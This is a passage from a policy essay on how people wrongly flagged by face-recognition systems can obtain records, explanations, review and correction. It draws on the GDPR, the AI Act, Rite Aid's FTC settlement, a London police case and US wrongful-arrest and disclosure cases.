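The guard may tell a flagged shopper only that she has to leave. If she doesn't know that software was involved, she may blame the guard's prejudice and never ask for the software's records. If the guard follows her around the shop without speaking to her, she may not notice anything.

Under the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, the supermarket must tell customers what it does with their data, and it can do much of this with a sign and a web page. A customer can't learn from either that the software has flagged her. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require deployers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III to tell people if such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The Act does not specify when deployers must tell them, so a supermarket might argue that its sign is enough.

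In the French trial of software that detected events at large gatherings, posters near the sites listed what the software looked for and carried a code linking to a page about people's rights. The railway SNCF put up 150. The Comité d'évaluation found that many were so small that even people who knew about the trial overlooked them. It accepted the decision not to put posters right beside the cameras, where they might have encouraged vandalism or made detection less effective. During the Olympic Games, SNCF received no requests for access to data, and 32 people viewed its web page about the trial.

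The committee suggests that few people made requests because they either did not see the posters or did not feel the trial concerned them. In a survey it commissioned, 61% of respondents had heard of the trial, but only one in five said they knew exactly what it was. There may also have been little to challenge. The software did not identify anyone, and its alerts led to only 7 interventions at SNCF and 62 at the Paris transport operator RATP. The low number of requests therefore doesn't show that people were content or that the posters failed to reach the people who needed them.

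### Obtaining the record

Article 15 of the GDPR gives the shopper a right to a copy of her personal data, whether or not a person checked the alert. She could ask for the camera image of her face, the match score, the time and any note the guard made. She can also ask who received the data, and the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in January 2023 that an organisation must normally name the actual recipients. This would show her whether other shops or the police had received the alert. The supermarket has a month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex.

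By then the images may be gone. The French operators kept their recordings for very different periods:

| Operator | Recordings kept for | Access requests | Requests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF | 14 days | 11 | 3 |
| RATP | 24 hours | 3 | None: the software had not flagged any of the applicants |
| City of Cannes | 30 days | 0 | None |

The Comité d'évaluation explains that an employee had to find each applicant by hand while the recording still existed, using details such as the time, place, the person's clothes and a photograph. The employee then had to hide everyone else in the picture. SNCF did this for 24 video sequences to answer three requests. It turned down the others because the station was not part of the trial or the applicant had given too little information.

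Someone who was stopped should be easier to find in the records, because the alert has a time and a camera number. But those details usually stop being personal data once the operator deletes the images. The committee suggests a possible exception when police stop someone because of an alert, since the log entry can still be linked to that person. Deployers could avoid the question by keeping the image and log entry whenever an alert leads to a stop or an exclusion. The shopper can help her case by writing to the supermarket the same day and asking it not to delete anything.

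The French trial offered almost no rights other than access. The decree behind it removed the right to object to the processing, and the committee found the right to erasure difficult to apply.

Other people's privacy also complicates access. Omnilert cited its privacy policy when it declined to share the picture of Taki Allen. Privacy is a weak reason to withhold a picture from the person it shows, and a European student could request a copy under Article 15. The supermarket shopper has a harder case, because one of the two images the guard compared shows someone else, who is labelled a thief.

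### Getting an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union established what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it supplied indicated that her credit standing was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

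The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. In a credit case, it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result.

That kind of explanation is less useful in face matching. The supermarket could tell the shopper that her score was 0.63 and the threshold was 0.60, but she cannot change her face or judge whether 0.63 indicates a close resemblance. She would learn more from the two pictures, the reason for the watchlist entry and the features the guard relied on.

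If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or another person's data, such as the other woman's picture, the judgment requires it to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found that such a blanket rule breaches the GDPR. A supermarket therefore cannot refuse all explanation merely because its vendor considers the scoring confidential.

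The shopper may still not be entitled to this explanation, because the law guarantees it only for decisions that count as solely automated, and the supermarket will argue that the guard was involved. She may also have to wait. CK won a final court decision in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing it decided that the company had already done enough, and the Court of Justice did not rule until more than five years after CK's win.

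Article 86 of the AI Act closes part of this gap because it also covers decisions that a person helped make. Someone affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An order to leave the only supermarket in a village might qualify more easily than a guard's request to look into a bag.

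The article also does not cover critical infrastructure systems or most gun detectors, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. EU or national law can make exceptions, which police forces are likely to want. The article gives a right to an explanation but not to a review or a correction. Because it depends on the Act's high-risk classification, the shopper probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

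### Review by someone new

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest a decision, but again only if the decision was solely automated. If the guard's check was meaningful, the shopper has no right under Article 22 to a second one. To get a second check, she may have to prove that the guard's check was not meaningful, which is difficult without the records.

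A supermarket can offer a review voluntarily, but the customer service desk may only ask the guard what happened. A new reviewer, like a second checker, should compare the two faces without knowing the earlier decisions. A reviewer who compares the same pictures may still make the same mistake, so the shopper should be able to add other kinds of evidence, such as identification or proof that she was at work during the theft.

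### Correcting the cause

The right correction depends on what went wrong. In this example, the watchlist entry is accurate but describes someone else. The shopper has no right to have another woman's entry deleted, and the software may flag her again on her next visit because her face has not changed. The supermarket could replace a blurred watchlist photograph, require a higher match score for that entry, or delete the entry if it keeps producing errors. It could also add the shopper's face to a list of people to ignore, but it would then have to keep her biometric data to prevent further false alerts.

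In other cases the software recognises the right person but the entry is wrong. BBC News reported in 2025 that staff at two Home Bargains shops in Manchester had told Danielle Horan to leave. She repeatedly messaged the retailer and Facewatch, which ran the face-matching system, before she learned that an entry wrongly accused her of not paying for about £10 of toilet roll. The match was correct, so an operator comparing the faces could not have caught the mistake. She needed somebody to check the accusation, and the GDPR's rights to rectification and erasure suit such cases well.

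Redress is the last step. Unlike the EU's product liability rules, the GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but the shopper must prove the breach and the harm. The compensation may not cover her legal fees, and many people in her place would probably settle for an apology and an assurance that it won't happen again.

### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, is the best-documented example of a deployer that offered almost none of these steps. The FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) describes a system the company used in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The agency's complaint, FTC (2023), sets out the alleged failures, which Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied.

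Rite Aid employees received an alert on their phones with the customer's picture, the watchlist picture and an instruction. For most watchlist entries, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally did not show the match score. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and told employees not to reveal it, so a customer's challenge would usually have failed at the start.

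The employees' impressions were the only check on a match, and Rite Aid had not taught them how to compare faces. They were supposed to call out the name on the entry before asking anyone to leave, but most entries had no name. When an alert's instructions were only to observe a customer or offer help, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. In one case they called the police about a Black woman whom the software had matched to a picture they described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

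Rite Aid also failed to correct entries that kept producing errors. Employees in the Bronx, New York, added one picture in May 2020. By July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them from shops in or near Los Angeles, on the other side of the country. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts. They labelled all of those "Bad Match", but the entry stayed active. The FTC says employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts between December 2019 and July 2020.

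A customer in Los Angeles could not have known any of this. Even if she had persuaded one manager that she was not the person in the picture, the same entry could have kept triggering alerts about people in other shops.

The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. A federal court entered its order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC. If the company uses other biometric surveillance, or returns to face recognition after the ban, it must follow procedures that correspond to most of the steps the shopper needs:

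- It must notify people when it adds their biometric data to a watchlist and when it acts against them because of an alert.
- It must display clear notices about the technology in its shops.
- It must investigate complaints about such actions and answer them in writing.
- It must delete the biometric information it collects within five years.

Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid Over Facial Recognition*, a law firm's summary, adds that Rite Aid must tell people how to complain if an alert leads to an action that could harm them, such as a report to the police. These protections would still apply if a guard confirmed the alert, because the FTC's *Decision and Order* covers systems that analyse biometric data "notwithstanding any assistance by a human being". This avoids the dispute over whether a decision was solely automated.

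The procedures still leave the review to the company that made the mistake, and they bind only Rite Aid. It may also never become clear whether they work, because Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, well before the ban could expire.

### The challenge to London's live face matching

When police act on an alert, the person can also ask a court whether the force is using the technology lawfully. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom police stopped near London Bridge in February 2024, brought such a claim with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. The judges dismissed it on 21 April 2026, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026).

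The software had matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Brothers can look very alike, so a careful officer might also make this mistake at first glance. Officers threatened Thompson with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints.

The court did not decide whether they had treated him properly, because the claim concerned the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024, more than six months after the stop. The claimants accepted that police may use live face matching, but argued that the policy left officers too free to choose where to use it and whom to look for. Human rights law requires rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The judges found that the policy met this standard because it limits deployments to three kinds of situation, sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior officers to authorise each use.

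The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. The judges also refused to admit expert reports on how widely the system was used and how well it worked, because these were not relevant to the legal question. Page (2026) writes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. An equality argument did succeed against South Wales Police in 2020. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

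Even if the challenge had succeeded, it would have changed the policy without explaining any individual match. Someone in Thompson's position who wants to know why officers did not accept his documents would do better to make a police complaint, request his data or sue over the stop itself.

### When a match leads to an arrest

A person facing criminal charges has stronger rights than a flagged shopper, including the right to a lawyer and a hearing before a judge. But they may spend months in jail before those rights help, and police may never mention that the case began with a software alert.

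Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, learned by chance that face recognition software had selected him. During questioning he held the suspect's picture next to his face, and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Police held him for about 30 hours. Under a 2024 settlement, the city paid him $300,000 and agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. Such an audit can find people who never learned that software had selected them.

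The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongly arrested after face matches. It examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by software despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. The count of wrongful arrests includes only those that came to light.

In a similar later case, New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over an indecent exposure in Manhattan. Software had listed him as a possible match, and the victim then picked his photograph. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case in July. The victim's choice did not independently confirm the software's match, because software that searches for similar faces tends to put a lookalike in front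 of the witness.

In July 2025, police in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she said she had never visited. WDAY, a local television station, reported that she spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in December. Her bank records showed purchases in Tennessee when the crimes took place. As with Alvi Choudhury, whom British police arrested over a burglary in a city he said he had never visited, investigators could have checked where she was at the time of the crimes before arresting her.

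### What the defence must be told

American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused if it could affect the outcome. Courts disagree about whether this includes the details of a face search that prosecutors don't intend to present at trial.

The most important ruling for defendants is *State v. Arteaga*, decided by a New Jersey appeals court in June 2023. After an armed robbery in 2019, the state's analysts searched for the robber's face and found no match. Detectives sent the footage to the New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses then picked him from photographs. His lawyers asked about the software and its error rates, the changes analysts had made to the image, the database, the analyst's qualifications and the other possible matches.

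The court ordered disclosure. It reasoned that the technology was new and its reliability untested in court, so the defence needed this information to question the investigation and to argue that someone else was guilty. The list of other candidates can be especially useful, because a jury might doubt that police had looked hard enough if the software gave a different man a higher score and nobody investigated him.

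A Florida appeals court reached the opposite result in *Lynch v. State* in 2018. Undercover officers had bought drugs from a man and photographed him, and an analyst's search returned several faces, including Willie Lynch's. Lynch argued that police had the wrong man and wanted to see the other pictures. The court upheld his conviction because he had not shown that any of them resembled the dealer, although this would have been hard to show without seeing them.

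Disclosure can also come too late to matter. Arteaga had spent years in jail awaiting trial. The Washington Post reported that he pleaded guilty rather than risk a longer separation from his children, so no jury considered the information he had won the right to see.

Disclosure also depends on the defence knowing there was a search. In 2024, the Post reported that officers often concealed their use of the software, for example by writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". A Maryland law in force since October 2024 requires prosecutors to disclose the use of face recognition, including the systems and databases searched. A duty to disclose without being asked helps defendants more than a right to request the information, because they may not know there was a search.

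### Objections and replies

Police and retailers worry that telling people about an alert will warn offenders. That risk is small when a guard has already told someone to leave, because the person knows they have been noticed, and the supermarket has little reason to conceal why. The risk is real when officers are covertly following a suspect, but the law can delay notice in such cases, as American law already does for wiretaps. Investigators must generally notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the interception ends, and a judge can postpone the notice for good cause. Delayed notice helps only if the deployer keeps the images until the person has had time to respond, so RATP's 24-hour retention period would be too short.

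Explanations could also help people evade detection. If a thief learns that a cap lowered his score below the threshold, he will wear one again. A wanted person might send an access request to find out whether police are looking for him. But a flagged person rarely needs to know a camera's weaknesses or see the full watchlist. The shopper would usually need only the two images and the reason for the entry, and an independent reviewer can examine anything that must stay secret.

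Under EU law, when a police force restricts a person's access to their data, the person can ask the data protection authority to check the records on their behalf. The authority may reply only that it has carried out the necessary checks, so the person cannot tell whether it found a mistake. The Court of Justice held in November 2023 that the person must be able to challenge this outcome in court. People would have more reason to trust an answer they cannot verify if the authority could also order corrections and reported each year how often it did so.

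The most serious objection to relying on a right to challenge alerts is that no later review can undo an armed stop. This is true, so the right cannot justify a weaker check before police act. A later explanation would not have spared the students at Kenwood from the officers' guns. A review can still prevent another stop if it leads the deployer to remove a bad entry, change how cancellations are communicated, or tell officers that a man has a brother on the watchlist.

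People are more likely to achieve such changes together, because each of them sees only one alert. The GDPR allows a non-profit to complain on behalf of the people affected, and countries can let it act even if none of them has asked it to. The AI Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to the authority that supervises the system. An organisation that collected complaints from several cities might have noticed that one picture from the Bronx was causing problems in Los Angeles.

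A deployer can find the same pattern without waiting for complaints. About 30 of that entry's alerts, fewer than 3%, had a recorded outcome, and all 30 were wrong. If a tenth of the entry's alerts had been correct, the chance that 30 chosen at random would all be wrong is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Employees probably didn't choose at random which outcomes to record, but 30 errors in a row were ample reason to suspend the entry and review it. Rite Aid would have lost very little under a rule that did this after the first three.
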